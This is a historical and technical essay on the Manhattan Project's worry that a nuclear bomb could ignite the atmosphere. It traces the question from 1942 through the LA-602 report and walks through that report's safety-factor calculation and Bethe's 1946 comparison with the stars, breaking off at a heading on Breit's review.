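# The atmospheric ignition calculation before the Trinity test and the problem of unforeseen technological catastrophe

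## How the question arose, from Berkeley in 1942 to the report of 1946

During the Second World War, physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could start a reaction in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere. They concluded that it could not, and the first test, at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, confirmed this. The episode is still discussed because it is an early case of scientists trying to work out in advance whether their own experiment could end life on Earth. It also reached a mass audience in 2023 through Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, in which General Leslie Groves asks whether pushing the button might destroy the world. Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) opens with that exchange.

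### Fission, fusion and burning air

An atomic nucleus is a tight cluster of protons, which carry positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. Very heavy nuclei release energy when they split (fission), and light ones release it when they join (fusion). A neutron that strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 can split it in two and release more neutrons. If enough uranium is close together, those neutrons split more nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn. In a bomb, this chain reaction is over within a millionth of a second. Air contains nothing that neutrons can split in this way, so the fission chain reaction cannot spread beyond the bomb's own material.

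The worry was about fusion. The wartime physicists used the word "thermonuclear"; "fusion" in this sense seems to date only from 1950, according to *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* (Chadwick and Reed, 2024). All nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, and they have to come very close before the short-range nuclear force can bind them. This repulsion creates the Coulomb barrier. Quantum mechanics gives a nucleus a small chance of passing through the barrier without enough energy to get over it ("tunnelling"), and that chance rises steeply with speed. The barrier rises with the charge of the nuclei. Deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, has one proton, while nitrogen, which makes up nearly four-fifths of the air, has seven. Two nitrogen nuclei therefore repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei at the same distance.

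Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as an area called the cross section, which is larger for likelier reactions. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the project's own technical history of the Los Alamos laboratory, describes it as the effective target that a nucleus presents to an incoming particle. The usual unit is the barn, 10^-24 square centimetres. In 1942 nobody had measured the cross section for a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei.

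Nuclear physicists state temperature as an energy. The particles of a gas move faster as it gets hotter, so their typical energy can be given in place of degrees. The unit is the electron volt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. One electron volt corresponds to about 11,600 degrees, and a million of them (1 MeV) to about 11.6 billion. The centre of the Sun, at some 15 million degrees, is at little more than a thousandth of an MeV.

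Heat sustains a thermonuclear burn, as neutrons sustain a fission chain reaction. Each reaction warms the surrounding material, which reacts in turn if it gets hot enough. But the material also loses energy, mainly by radiation but also by conduction. Hawkins and colleagues describe the ignition temperature as the point at which the reactions release energy as fast as the material loses it. For deuterium, the wartime estimate was 35 thousand electron volts, or about 400 million degrees. The question about the atmosphere was therefore whether nitrogen had an ignition temperature and, if so, whether a bomb could reach it.

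### Berkeley and Michigan, 1942

Physicists were already considering a fusion bomb when they began to worry about igniting the atmosphere. By the usual account, Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller at Columbia University in September or October 1941 that a fission bomb might create the heat and pressure needed for fusion. (Chadwick and Reed note that a 1942 letter dates Fermi's first discussions of the idea to 1939.) In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, gathered a handful of theorists at Berkeley, including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller presented his fusion weapon, the "Super", to the group, and this raised the question about the atmosphere. The historian Alex Wellerstein stresses this order of events in a comment in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). Nolan's film removes the worry from its context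 by moving the Super to a much later date.

In a 1991 interview, which the science journalist John Horgan transcribed, Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what would happen to the air if a bomb went off in it (Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Two nitrogen nuclei might collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a large amount of energy. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) adds that the group also considered nitrogen reacting with hydrogen from water vapour. Bethe also said that in 1942 they believed an atomic bomb would ignite liquid deuterium quite easily, and only later found out how hard that is. This belief makes Teller's question seem less eccentric than Bethe thought it was, because if fusion were easy to start in deuterium, it was reasonable to ask whether it might start elsewhere.

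Bethe, the leading authority on fusion in stars, quickly rejected the idea. He considered whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "incredibly unlikely". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts an earlier interview, from 1982, in which Bethe said he had not believed the idea from the first minute and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. He thought Teller changed his mind very quickly. Bethe won the argument, and these are his own recollections of it from forty and fifty years later.

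Oppenheimer meanwhile had taken the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. Compton was a sensible person to ask because he had won a Nobel Prize for his work on how X-rays and electrons interact. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* presents the trip as a consultation about how fast a fireball would lose energy as radiation, and whether that would keep the temperature down.

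The sources disagree about the date of this visit. Nautilus puts it in July 1943 and has Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos. Wiescher and Langanke put it in the summer of 1942 and have him taking a train from Berkeley. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Bethe remembered Oppenheimer leaving and returning while the Berkeley discussions were still under way, and two documents from 1942 support his account. Oppenheimer wrote up the meeting in a "Memorandum on Nuclear Reactions" on 20 August. On 18 September Compton wrote to James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators in Washington, about the fusion bomb, which he called "Oppenheimer's new result". Compton could hardly have needed an introduction to the subject in July 1943.

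These two documents are the closest we have to a contemporary record of the scare, but they establish little about it. The memorandum is still classified. Chadwick and Reed, who reproduce Compton's letter, infer that its awed tone about the weapon's power probably owes something to the talk about the atmosphere. The accounts of what the two men said at the lake come from Compton's memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) and from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Buck's article is also the source of the often-repeated "three in a million" chance of disaster. Many of her quotations match the memoir almost word for word, and Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place.

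### What was on paper before the test

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, and by Bethe's account Teller set Konopinski to work on the problem there. The two men reportedly wrote a report on it that year, numbered LA-001. Historians know of it from references, but it was never published, so outsiders cannot compare it with later work. Bethe recalled that Konopinski produced "one or two very good papers", which is consistent with the existence of an earlier report.

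The fullest description of the early work is a paragraph in the philosopher David Hawkins's volume of the *Manhattan District History*. Hawkins wrote that in the project's first period the physicists gave "the most careful attention" to whether a thermonuclear reaction might start in the light elements of the atmosphere or the Earth's crust. The easiest reaction to start, if any would start, was nitrogen with nitrogen. To be conservative, the physicists assumed that only the most energetic of the possible reactions would occur, and that the cross sections had the highest values that theory allowed. Even so, energy losses exceeded production at every temperature. At 3 MeV, about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was a hundred times higher than the calculated starting temperature of the deuterium reaction, and it exceeded any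 temperature in a fission bomb by even more.

Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" ruled out igniting the atmosphere. He based this on the Coulomb forces of the nucleus, which he counted among the best understood things in modern physics. In the less often quoted sentences that follow, he wrote that the "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained, because mass is in theory convertible into energy. He was confident in ruling out the thermonuclear route, the only one anybody knew of, but his only argument against unknown routes was the general stability of matter in the universe. He also admitted an "almost complete absence of real knowledge" about what makes stars explode.

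Hawkins's passage is good testimony, though not the calculation itself, and it has a weakness as evidence of what the physicists knew in July 1945. He wrote in 1946 and 1947, when the later report was in preparation or newly finished, and may have taken figures from it. However, he places the work among the matters discussed before and around the laboratory's opening conference in April 1943, and he had free access to the project's files and people.

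Physicists also did relevant experiments. According to Wiescher, a group at the University of Notre Dame used an 8-million-volt accelerator in secret from 1942 to study how electrons and radiation interact with matter. He writes that the results provided a basis for estimating how much energy the Trinity fireball would radiate away, and that they confirmed Compton's estimates. The wartime results were classified, and he reconstructs part of the story from what the experimenters published later. The ignition calculation also depended on the rate at which nitrogen would fuse, which nobody measured until the 1950s. For this reason Wiescher and Langanke hold that before Trinity nobody could strictly call ignition impossible, but Bethe insisted to Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" by then.

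### Trinity and Teller's letter

By the night of the test, the subject had become a joke, and Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. In one version of the story, the bet was on whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe said that Fermi did not believe any of it and wanted to relieve the tension, and that a few people may have taken the bet. Bethe was worried about the initiator, a component he had helped design, and expected that if anything went wrong, the bomb would fizzle.

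Conant, who was not a nuclear physicist, was watching too. He had expected a quick bright flash, but the white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. His first thought was that the "transformational of the atmosphere", which people near him had joked about a few minutes earlier, "had actually occurred". His alarm was a reflex to something nobody had seen before, so it is poor evidence of how likely ignition was. But it shows that the idea had spread well beyond the theorists, and that at least one senior official had not put it entirely out of his mind.

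A letter that Teller wrote to Fermi on 31 October 1945, three and a half months after the test, is better evidence of the state of opinion. In it Teller answered likely questions about the Super, including whether it might ignite the air. He wrote that careful calculation had shown "not the remotest possibility" of this. He added that in his opinion the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions of that time rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Extrapolation here means applying a theory to conditions that physicists have not measured. The further those conditions are from the measured ones, the more room there is for something unexpected.

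The remark confirms that the physicists had reached conclusions before Trinity, which matters because no calculation from before the test is publicly available. It is harder to say how much doubt it shows they had. Teller had a motive to exaggerate that summer's uncertainty, because he wanted the Super built and its risk would look smaller beside a greater one already survived in July. But he was writing privately to Fermi, who had been at the test and knew the physics as well as anyone, so he is unlikely to have invented the uncertainty entirely.

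Bethe, by contrast, grew more dismissive of the danger over time. After the war he told the Senate's atomic energy committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea, as Time reported. In a 1976 reply quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In 1991 he called it "absolute nonsense". Physicists had learned more in the meantime, which explains some of the change. Wellerstein suspects, in his comment to Horgan, that Bethe was also sick of the subject by then and played down both the effort and the lingering concern of 1945. Wellerstein credits Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine* with showing that the question was not so easy to dismiss at the time, though he does not accept all of Ellsberg's argument. Bethe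 also told Horgan that Compton had given his interview in perhaps 1947 or 1948, some eleven years too early. These are reasons to prefer the letter of 1945 to the interview of 1991 as evidence of how sure people felt, though they don't cast doubt on Bethe's physics.

### The report of 1946

Almost everyone cites LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It finds that hot air always loses energy faster than nitrogen fusion could supply it. The report is usually dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Other dates given for it, including April 1946 and 23 August 1946, also fall after the test, and 23 August may only be the day a document room logged a copy.

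It is not known why the three men wrote it up then. A letter from Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, may have prompted them. It reached Groves in March 1946, when the Navy was preparing Operation Crossroads, a series of tests in the Pacific that included an underwater explosion. Bridgman feared a fusion reaction in the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but complained that even the best mind lacks the imagination to foresee what happens far into new territory, and that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. The timing fits, but the connection is a guess. LA-602 itself discusses thermonuclear bombs and fission bombs much larger than any then planned.

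Oppenheimer set in motion the calculations of 1942 and 1943, which preceded the 1946 report, LA-602. Popular accounts often get this order wrong. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) states that Teller and Konopinski announced their findings, under the title LA-602, six months before the test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, though more careful, also confuses the two when he quotes the end of LA-602 in a footnote as the end of "the report commissioned by Oppenheimer". Bostrom uses the episode to introduce what he calls a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology whose hidden danger devastates civilization by accident.

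The date matters because it changes how to read the passage Bostrom quotes. LA-602 says at the end that the argument is complex, that it lacks satisfactory experimental foundations, and that further work is "highly desirable". If the report had been written before Trinity, those lines would be a warning that the project's leaders read and ignored. But it was written afterward, so the lines are about bombs not yet built, and the men who wrote them had already seen one explode without igniting the atmosphere. LA-001 may have contained a similar caution, a stronger one, or none.

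The date of release is also uncertain. Nautilus says that LA-602 stayed classified until 1973, while Wiescher and Langanke say 1979. Copies are stamped "verified unclassified", so 1979 may be the year someone checked an earlier release. Either way, the public had Buck's version of the story for well over a decade before it could read the calculation, though Los Alamos distributed Hawkins's history, with its one paragraph of results, in December 1961. The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley began the best-known public quarrel over the question in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, and Bethe responded that atmospheric ignition was "simply impossible". If 1979 is correct, the report was still secret during that quarrel.

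## Why air does not burn: the 1946 calculation step by step

LA-602 compares how fast fusion would heat a region of very hot air with how fast that air would cool. A reaction can spread only if fusion heats each new region faster than the region cools, so if cooling is faster at every temperature, no bomb can ignite the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". The reaction dies out when this ratio is above 1.

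Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate the cooling fairly well, because physicists already understood how fast electrons radiate. The heating depended on the cross section for nitrogen fusion, which had not been measured. They dealt with this by "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". They used the largest value that seemed physically reasonable for any number they lacked, and generally left out cooling processes they were unsure about.

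The safety factor is therefore a lower limit. A value of 1.6 would mean that air would still cool faster than it heated even if nitrogen were as reactive as the three men could imagine, not that the real atmosphere comes close to burning. The argument works without accurate knowledge of nitrogen, which is a great advantage when there are no measurements. But it holds only if the assumptions are the worst possible, so a critic of LA-602 would have to look for one that is not.

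### Why nitrogen was the fuel to fear

Fusion releases energy when the products are more tightly bound than the original nuclei. Oxygen, argon and the other rare gases in the air already have very stable nuclei, so fusing them would release comparatively little energy. Nitrogen-14, the most common form of nitrogen, has seven protons and seven neutrons and is less stable. Wiescher and Langanke explain that it also breaks up more easily than oxygen. When two nitrogen nuclei collide, their 28 protons and neutrons therefore tend to regroup into one light fragment and one heavy one.

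The most energetic regrouping of this kind produces magnesium-24 and an alpha particle, a helium nucleus of two protons and two neutrons. It releases 17.7 MeV by the figures of the time, or 17.2 MeV by modern nuclear masses. The reaction that Bethe remembered Teller describing, which makes oxygen and carbon, releases only about 10.5 MeV. Two nitrogen nuclei can also merge into a single silicon nucleus, which releases more energy than either reaction. But such mergers are rare, and their energy comes out as gamma rays, which escape through the air without helping to sustain the reaction. Konopinski and his colleagues assumed that every fusion released 17.7 MeV, as if all of them made magnesium.

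Hydrogen needed separate attention because, although dry air contains very little, a bomb over the sea could raise large clouds of steam. A hydrogen nucleus, which is a single proton, can merge with nitrogen-14 to form oxygen-15, but most of the energy again leaves as a gamma ray. It can also react with the heavier nitrogen-15 to give carbon and an alpha particle. That reaction would sustain burning better, but only about one nitrogen nucleus in 270 is nitrogen-15. The three men also put the largest plausible cross section for protons on nitrogen at about 1 barn, half of what they allowed for nitrogen on nitrogen.

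The fragments from the first fusions might strike fresh nitrogen and react. For once, measurements were available. Experimenters had fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen and found cross sections that peaked at only about an eighth of a barn. Secondary reactions could therefore add little to the primary reaction, to which LA-602 had already assigned a cross section of 2 barns.

### The heat that fusion could supply

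The figure of 2 barns comes from the size of the nuclei. Two spheres touch when the distance between their centres equals the sum of their radii, and the area of a circle with that distance as its radius is called the geometric cross section. For an area of 2 barns, the distance is about 8 × 10^-13 centimetres. Using this figure means assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse.

LA-602 contains two versions of the calculation. In the milder one, the cross section reaches 2 barns only at roughly 9 MeV, when the nuclei have enough energy to overcome the Coulomb barrier. Below that it falls steeply, following the tunnelling probability that the physicist George Gamow worked out. In the harsher version, the cross section is 2 barns at every energy, as if the barrier did not exist.

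The harsher version leaves out the barrier, which is the strongest reason for thinking that air is safe and the basis of Bethe's dismissal. The three men were asking whether air would burn even without it. Wiescher and Langanke note that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. At five million degrees, the standard tunnelling formula gives a nitrogen fusion rate about 250 powers of ten below the one used in the harsher version.

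The heating rate for each nitrogen nucleus is then

gain = ½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10^19), σ is the cross section and v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Strictly, one has to average the product of σ and v over all the speeds present in a hot gas. Gamow and Teller had introduced that method in 1938 to calculate how stars burn, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

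At a temperature of 0.1 MeV, a little over a billion degrees, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at about 1.9 × 10^8 centimetres per second. Multiplying this speed by the fusion cross-section of 2 barns and by N, the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, gives 15,000 fusions per second for each nucleus. Each fusion releases 17.7 MeV, shared between two nuclei, so each nucleus gains 0.13 MeV per microsecond. Speed grows with the square root of temperature, so the gain at any temperature T, in MeV, is 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond.

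### The heat that radiation carries off

At such temperatures atoms have lost all their electrons, and air is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. An electron that passes close to a nucleus swerves, and a charged particle that swerves emits an X-ray. Physicists call this radiation bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation", because the electron slows down as it emits. The nuclei radiate very little because they are too heavy to swerve much. Air is very transparent to the X-rays, so they carry their energy out of the hot region.

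For electrons moving well below the speed of light, the loss for each nitrogen nucleus is

loss = 7 × N × 7² × (16/3) × α × r² × mc² × v

The first 7 is the number of electrons per nitrogen nucleus, and 7² is the square of the nuclear charge, which deflects them. The constant α is about 1/137 and sets the strength of the electric force. The length r is the "classical radius" of the electron, 2.8 × 10^-13 centimetres. The energy equivalent of the electron's mass is mc² (0.511 MeV), and v is now the average speed of the electrons. With these values, the loss is about 1.45 × √T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature of the electrons in MeV. At 0.1 MeV the loss is 0.46 and the gain is 0.13, so air at that temperature would lose energy about three and a half times as fast as fusion supplied it.

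The density N appears once in each formula, so it cancels in the ratio of loss to gain. Compressing the air, as a bomb's shock wave does, speeds up burning and cooling in the same proportion. Temperature also cancels, as long as the nuclei and electrons are equally hot and the electrons are not moving too close to the speed of light.

A nitrogen nucleus has seven times the charge of a deuterium nucleus and comes with seven electrons instead of one. The radiation loss is proportional to the number of electrons and to the square of the nuclear charge, so the loss per nucleus is 343 times as large as in deuterium at the same temperature and the same number of nuclei per cubic centimetre. This explains much of the difference between nitrogen and deuterium. Nitrogen's high charge also hinders ignition by keeping the nuclei apart, but the harsher version of the calculation in LA-602 leaves out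 this effect and relies entirely on the radiation loss.

One objection is that the radiation might not escape. Wiescher and Langanke point out that energy takes millions of years to leave the Sun, so nuclei, electrons and radiation there all settle at one temperature. The Trinity fireball was also opaque and briefly trapped its heat. A large enough mass of burning air might therefore seem able to trap enough heat to keep itself burning.

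Konopinski and his colleagues answered this in their introduction. Trapped radiation has to fill the whole space, and the energy required rises as the fourth power of its temperature. They wrote that the reaction would fall short by many orders of magnitude, and a short calculation supports them. If every nitrogen nucleus in a volume of air fused and all the energy stayed inside, the radiation would reach about 17 million degrees. That is close to the temperature at the centre of the Sun, but nitrogen does not fuse there at any useful rate. The Sun fuses hydrogen, which has a far lower barrier to fusion, at a density that only the weight of a star can maintain. Reaching a temperature of 0.1 MeV in air would take more than ten million times as much energy as fusing all its nitrogen would release.

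### Why the margin shrinks as the air gets hotter

The ratio of three and a half does not hold at every temperature, because nuclei and electrons do not stay equally hot. Fusion gives its energy to fast nuclei, which share it quickly with other nuclei of similar weight. A nitrogen nucleus is about 25,000 times as heavy as an electron, so very little energy passes between them when they collide. The electrons therefore warm up slowly while they radiate quickly, and they settle at the temperature where they gain energy from the nuclei as fast as they lose it as X-rays.

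When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, that balance leaves the electrons at less than half an MeV. Cooler electrons radiate less, so the nuclei keep more of their heat and go on fusing, which reduces the safety margin. The table shows the size of this effect, using a cross section of 2 barns throughout. Gains and losses are in MeV per microsecond per nitrogen nucleus, and the electron energy of 0.4 MeV in the last row is a round figure.

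| Temperature of nuclei | Temperature of electrons | Gain | Loss | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MeV | 0.1 MeV | 0.13 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| 3 MeV | 3 MeV | 0.73 | about 29 | about 40 |
| 10 MeV | 10 MeV | 1.3 | about 130 | about 100 |
| 10 MeV | 0.4 MeV | 1.3 | about 2.1 | about 1.6 |

The second and third rows are so high because electrons at those temperatures travel at almost the speed of light, where they radiate far more than the simple formula predicts. If the electrons kept up with the nuclei, air would become safer as it got hotter. Because they lag, the ratio falls instead, and LA-602 puts the minimum at about 1.6, just above 10 MeV. (The three men made a plotting error, which somebody found only in 2026, and the correct minimum on their own assumptions is somewhat higher.)

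In the last row, the loss exceeds the gain only because fast electrons radiate more than the simple formula predicts. For electrons at 0.4 MeV, that formula would give a loss of about 0.9, which is less than the gain. The true loss is a little more than twice that. So where the margin is narrowest, the result depends on calculating two fairly subtle effects correctly, one that lowers the loss and one that raises it. The abstract of LA-602 describes the falling ratio as the only disquieting feature of the result.

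The official history by Hawkins and colleagues gives a much larger margin, a factor of 60 at 3 MeV. Temperature explains only part of the difference from 1.6, because with the lag of the electrons included, the harsher assumption gives a ratio of only about 2 at 3 MeV. Perhaps the earlier calculation treated the electrons as being as hot as the nuclei, which would give a factor of about 40, as in the second row of the table, and more with a slightly smaller cross section. If this guess is right, the physicists had a larger margin in mind at Trinity than they found when they looked again a year later, because they had left out the electrons' lag.

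To use up a margin of 1.6, the nitrogen cross section would have to exceed 3.2 barns, so nuclei would have to react at a distance of about 10 × 10^-13 centimetres instead of 8. That increase of a quarter is hard to justify, because the nuclear force falls off very quickly outside the nucleus and 2 barns was already a generous estimate of the target's size. The calculation also assumed that every contact leads to fusion and that every fusion takes the most energetic route, which adds a further margin of safety. Even so, Konopinski and his colleagues wrote at this point that a better experimental knowledge of the cross section seemed desirable.

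### How big a bomb it would take

The energy budget shows that air at 10 MeV would cool, whatever had heated it. LA-602 then considers separately whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature.

To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would have to heat a large enough volume of air. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release 17.7 MeV, and an alpha particle carries off about 15 MeV of it. If the particle leaves the hot region before sharing that energy, the region cools and the reaction stops. In ordinary air, the particle stops within a few tens of centimetres because it loses its energy to slow electrons. In air at billions of degrees, the electrons are already moving fast and absorb much less energy, so the particle travels much farther. Konopinski and his colleagues took the distance to be 57 metres, and concluded that a bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius.

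A sphere of that size has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres and contains 3 × 10^31 nitrogen nuclei. The average energy of a particle in a gas is one and a half times the temperature, so nuclei at 10 MeV carry 15 MeV each. Adding a smaller share for the electrons brings the total to about 5 × 10^32 MeV. Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases 5 × 10^26 MeV. The bomb would therefore have to fission about a million kilograms, and all of the energy would have to go into heating the sphere.

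Trinity released the equivalent of about 20,000 tons of TNT by fissioning roughly one kilogram of material. The required energy is about 19 billion tons, nearly 400 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Most of a fission bomb's energy leaves as radiation rather than in hot nuclei, and LA-602 allows at most 1 per cent for heating the air in the required way. On that basis Trinity fell short by a factor of about a hundred million.

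Even this estimate overstates the bomb's ability to heat air, because it counts only energy and ignores temperature. A fission bomb is far cooler than 10 MeV, and heat does not flow from a cooler body to a hotter one, so adding more uranium would not by itself bring air to that temperature.

Teller's hydrogen bomb was a more serious candidate. Deuterium nuclei have a single charge, so they make electrons radiate much less, and more of the energy stays in fast particles. Hawkins and colleagues equate the energy in one kilogram of deuterium with 85,000 tons of TNT. At that rate, the 57-metre sphere would need about 225 tonnes of deuterium, which would fill about 1,300 cubic metres as a liquid. This is consistent with the abstract of LA-602, which mentions bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

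The three men also considered nitrogen fusion that produces oxygen and carbon instead of magnesium and alpha particles. These products would have more charge and would stop sooner, so a sphere 7 metres in radius might be enough for ignition. It has less than a five-hundredth of the volume of the earlier sphere, and heating it would take about 35 million tons of TNT, which is within the range of hydrogen bombs built later. But this reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, which raises the minimum safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7. The smaller sphere, though easier to heat, would therefore cool faster.

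Several other processes would reduce the energy available. Very hot air, for example, expands violently and cools as it pushes the surrounding air outwards. LA-602 acknowledges further effects of this kind but leaves them out, in keeping with its policy.

### Cooling by Compton scattering

If somebody did build a bomb of that size, another cooling process would begin. It is named after Arthur Compton, who had found that an X-ray loses energy when it bounces off an electron at rest. In very hot air the exchange usually goes the other way, because the electrons have more energy than most of the X-rays they collide with. The electron loses energy to the X-ray and then draws more from the nuclei, which cools them.

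Collisions between X-rays and electrons hardly matter in a small hot region, because the X-rays leave before they hit anything. In air of normal density, an X-ray travels about 40 metres on average before it meets an electron, and the most energetic ones go further. Many of the X-rays produced inside a 57-metre sphere would therefore collide on their way out. A single collision can multiply the energy of a weak X-ray several times when the electrons are at 0.4 MeV. The safety factor of 1.6 is based only on bremsstrahlung, so it understates the energy losses from a sphere of this size.

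Compton scattering would also cool a reaction that had begun in the 7-metre sphere and then grown. Konopinski and his colleagues modelled the edge of a large burning region as a flat wall of fire moving through cold air, with X-rays diffusing through the hot layer behind it. They estimated that the scattering would become important once the wall had moved about a hundred metres. The atmosphere is many kilometres deep, so this extra cooling would begin after the fire had crossed only a small fraction of it.

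Later accounts often omit this part of the argument. Wiescher and Langanke take the abstract to mean that the danger remained for more powerful bombs. They quote its statement that air could reach such temperatures only with bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration", but leave out the next sentence, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* includes. There, Teller and his colleagues state that even with those larger bombs, Compton scattering would provide a further safety factor and make a chain reaction in air impossible. They may have been wrong about this, but they did not leave the question open for larger bombs.

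### What the three men left open

The word "impossible" in the abstract is stronger than the argument in the body of the report. The abstract begins more cautiously, with the claim that no self-propagating reaction "is likely to be started". Near the end, Konopinski and his colleagues admit that their estimates for the burning wall may be somewhat in error. They argue that Compton scattering must eventually put the reaction out as long as the fire advances as a simple flat front, but they allow a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" could keep itself going.

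They give no example of a more complicated fire, and it is hard to see how one could exist. The shape of the front affects Compton scattering, which depends on how much hot air the X-rays have to cross. It doesn't affect the basic comparison of fusion and bremsstrahlung, which holds for any transparent hot air at any density. A more complicated fire would also have to avoid losing its energy to bremsstrahlung, and if it did so by trapping the radiation, it would run out of energy long before it reached a useful temperature. Such a fire is therefore possible only if the safety factor is wrong.

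"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also concedes that even if the burning stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination might be catastrophic on a worldwide scale. The paper gives no figure for the energy, but if all the nitrogen within 300 metres fused, it would release about 1.5 million megatons, some 30,000 times as much as the Soviet test of 1961. Showing that the reaction cannot spread without limit is therefore not enough to show that the bomb is safe. The safety factor and the size of the bomb have to rule out the smaller disaster, because Compton scattering would take effect too late to prevent it.

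In their conclusion, the three men judged it unreasonable to expect that the nitrogen reaction could spread at all, and thought unlimited spread even less likely. They then asked for further work, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. The calculation showed that the most useful experiment would be to fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen in an accelerator and find out whether the cross section came anywhere near 2 barns.

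## How the calculation was checked after 1946

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left three problems unresolved in LA-602. Nobody had measured the nitrogen cross section, no outsider had reviewed the argument, and the three men could not rule out a kind of burning that they had not modelled. Other physicists addressed these problems over the following decades, but a simpler argument for safety was already in print when LA-602 was finished.

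### Bethe's comparison with the stars

Bethe published it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 March 1946, five months before the date on LA-602. The Navy's Crossroads tests were approaching, and scientists were writing to him about whether a bomb could ignite the sea. Bridgman's worried letter, which ended up with Groves, was addressed to Bethe. The public was nervous too. Wiescher records that Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, promised in a speech that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water and would "not destroy gravity".

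Bethe (1946) first considered how hot a bomb makes the air or water around it. Most of a bomb's weight is material that does not explode, such as the firing mechanism and the shell that reflects neutrons back into the core. This material absorbs heat, so the air or water outside reaches only about a million degrees. The centres of ordinary stars were then estimated to be at about 20 million. Nuclear reactions slow down enormously as the temperature falls, so any reaction that is slow in a star must be even slower around a bomb.

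Stars burn slowly. Physicists then believed that stars burned mainly by fusing hydrogen with carbon or nitrogen. At the Sun's temperature, these reactions would take several million years to use up the carbon, which is at least 10^14 times too slow for an explosion. Two hydrogen nuclei can also fuse with each other. This is the most likely reaction at a million degrees because it has the lowest possible Coulomb barrier, but the nuclei have to emit a positron (a positively charged electron) as they collide, which very rarely happens. Even at 20 million degrees, the reaction would take billions of years, which is 10^17 times too slow.

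Bethe's correspondents asked why the Sun could burn if water could not. He answered that the Sun's heat takes a very long time to escape, so a slow reaction is enough to replace it. A bomb heats a small volume with cold water all around it, and radiation would carry the heat away almost at once. Bethe calculated that even if the water were as hot as the centre of the Sun, the reactions would fall short of replacing that heat by a factor of at least 10^26.

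Bethe also addressed the objection that such arguments stretch present knowledge too far. A few months earlier, Teller had told Fermi that the conclusions reached before Trinity rested on long extrapolations. Bethe disagreed because the nuclei around a bomb collide at lower energies than physicists normally use in the laboratory, and he thought extrapolating downwards was much safer than extrapolating upwards, where new phenomena are bound to appear. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react far more readily than at neighbouring energies. Bethe wrote that even with the strongest possible resonance, the result was many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

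Both men may have been right, because they may have had different energies in mind. In the air around a real bomb, the extrapolation does go from higher energies to lower ones. But the worst case in LA-602 involves air at 10 MeV, and nobody had collided nitrogen nuclei at such energies.

Bethe found further evidence in the stars, which contain all the elements common in air and water. If any of these elements reacted readily below 20 million degrees, the stars would have used it up or would shine much more brightly. He treated this evidence as supplementary because the temperatures inside stars are themselves calculated from theory.

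Bethe's argument has a weakness: it depends on the bomb's surroundings staying fairly cool. He acknowledged this and called a detailed study "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb. LA-602 avoids the problem by considering air at any temperature. Bethe also relied on the Coulomb barrier, which the more pessimistic version of LA-602 ignores. The two arguments share hardly any assumptions, so a mistake in one would not invalidate the other.

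### Breit's review for the hydrogen bomb

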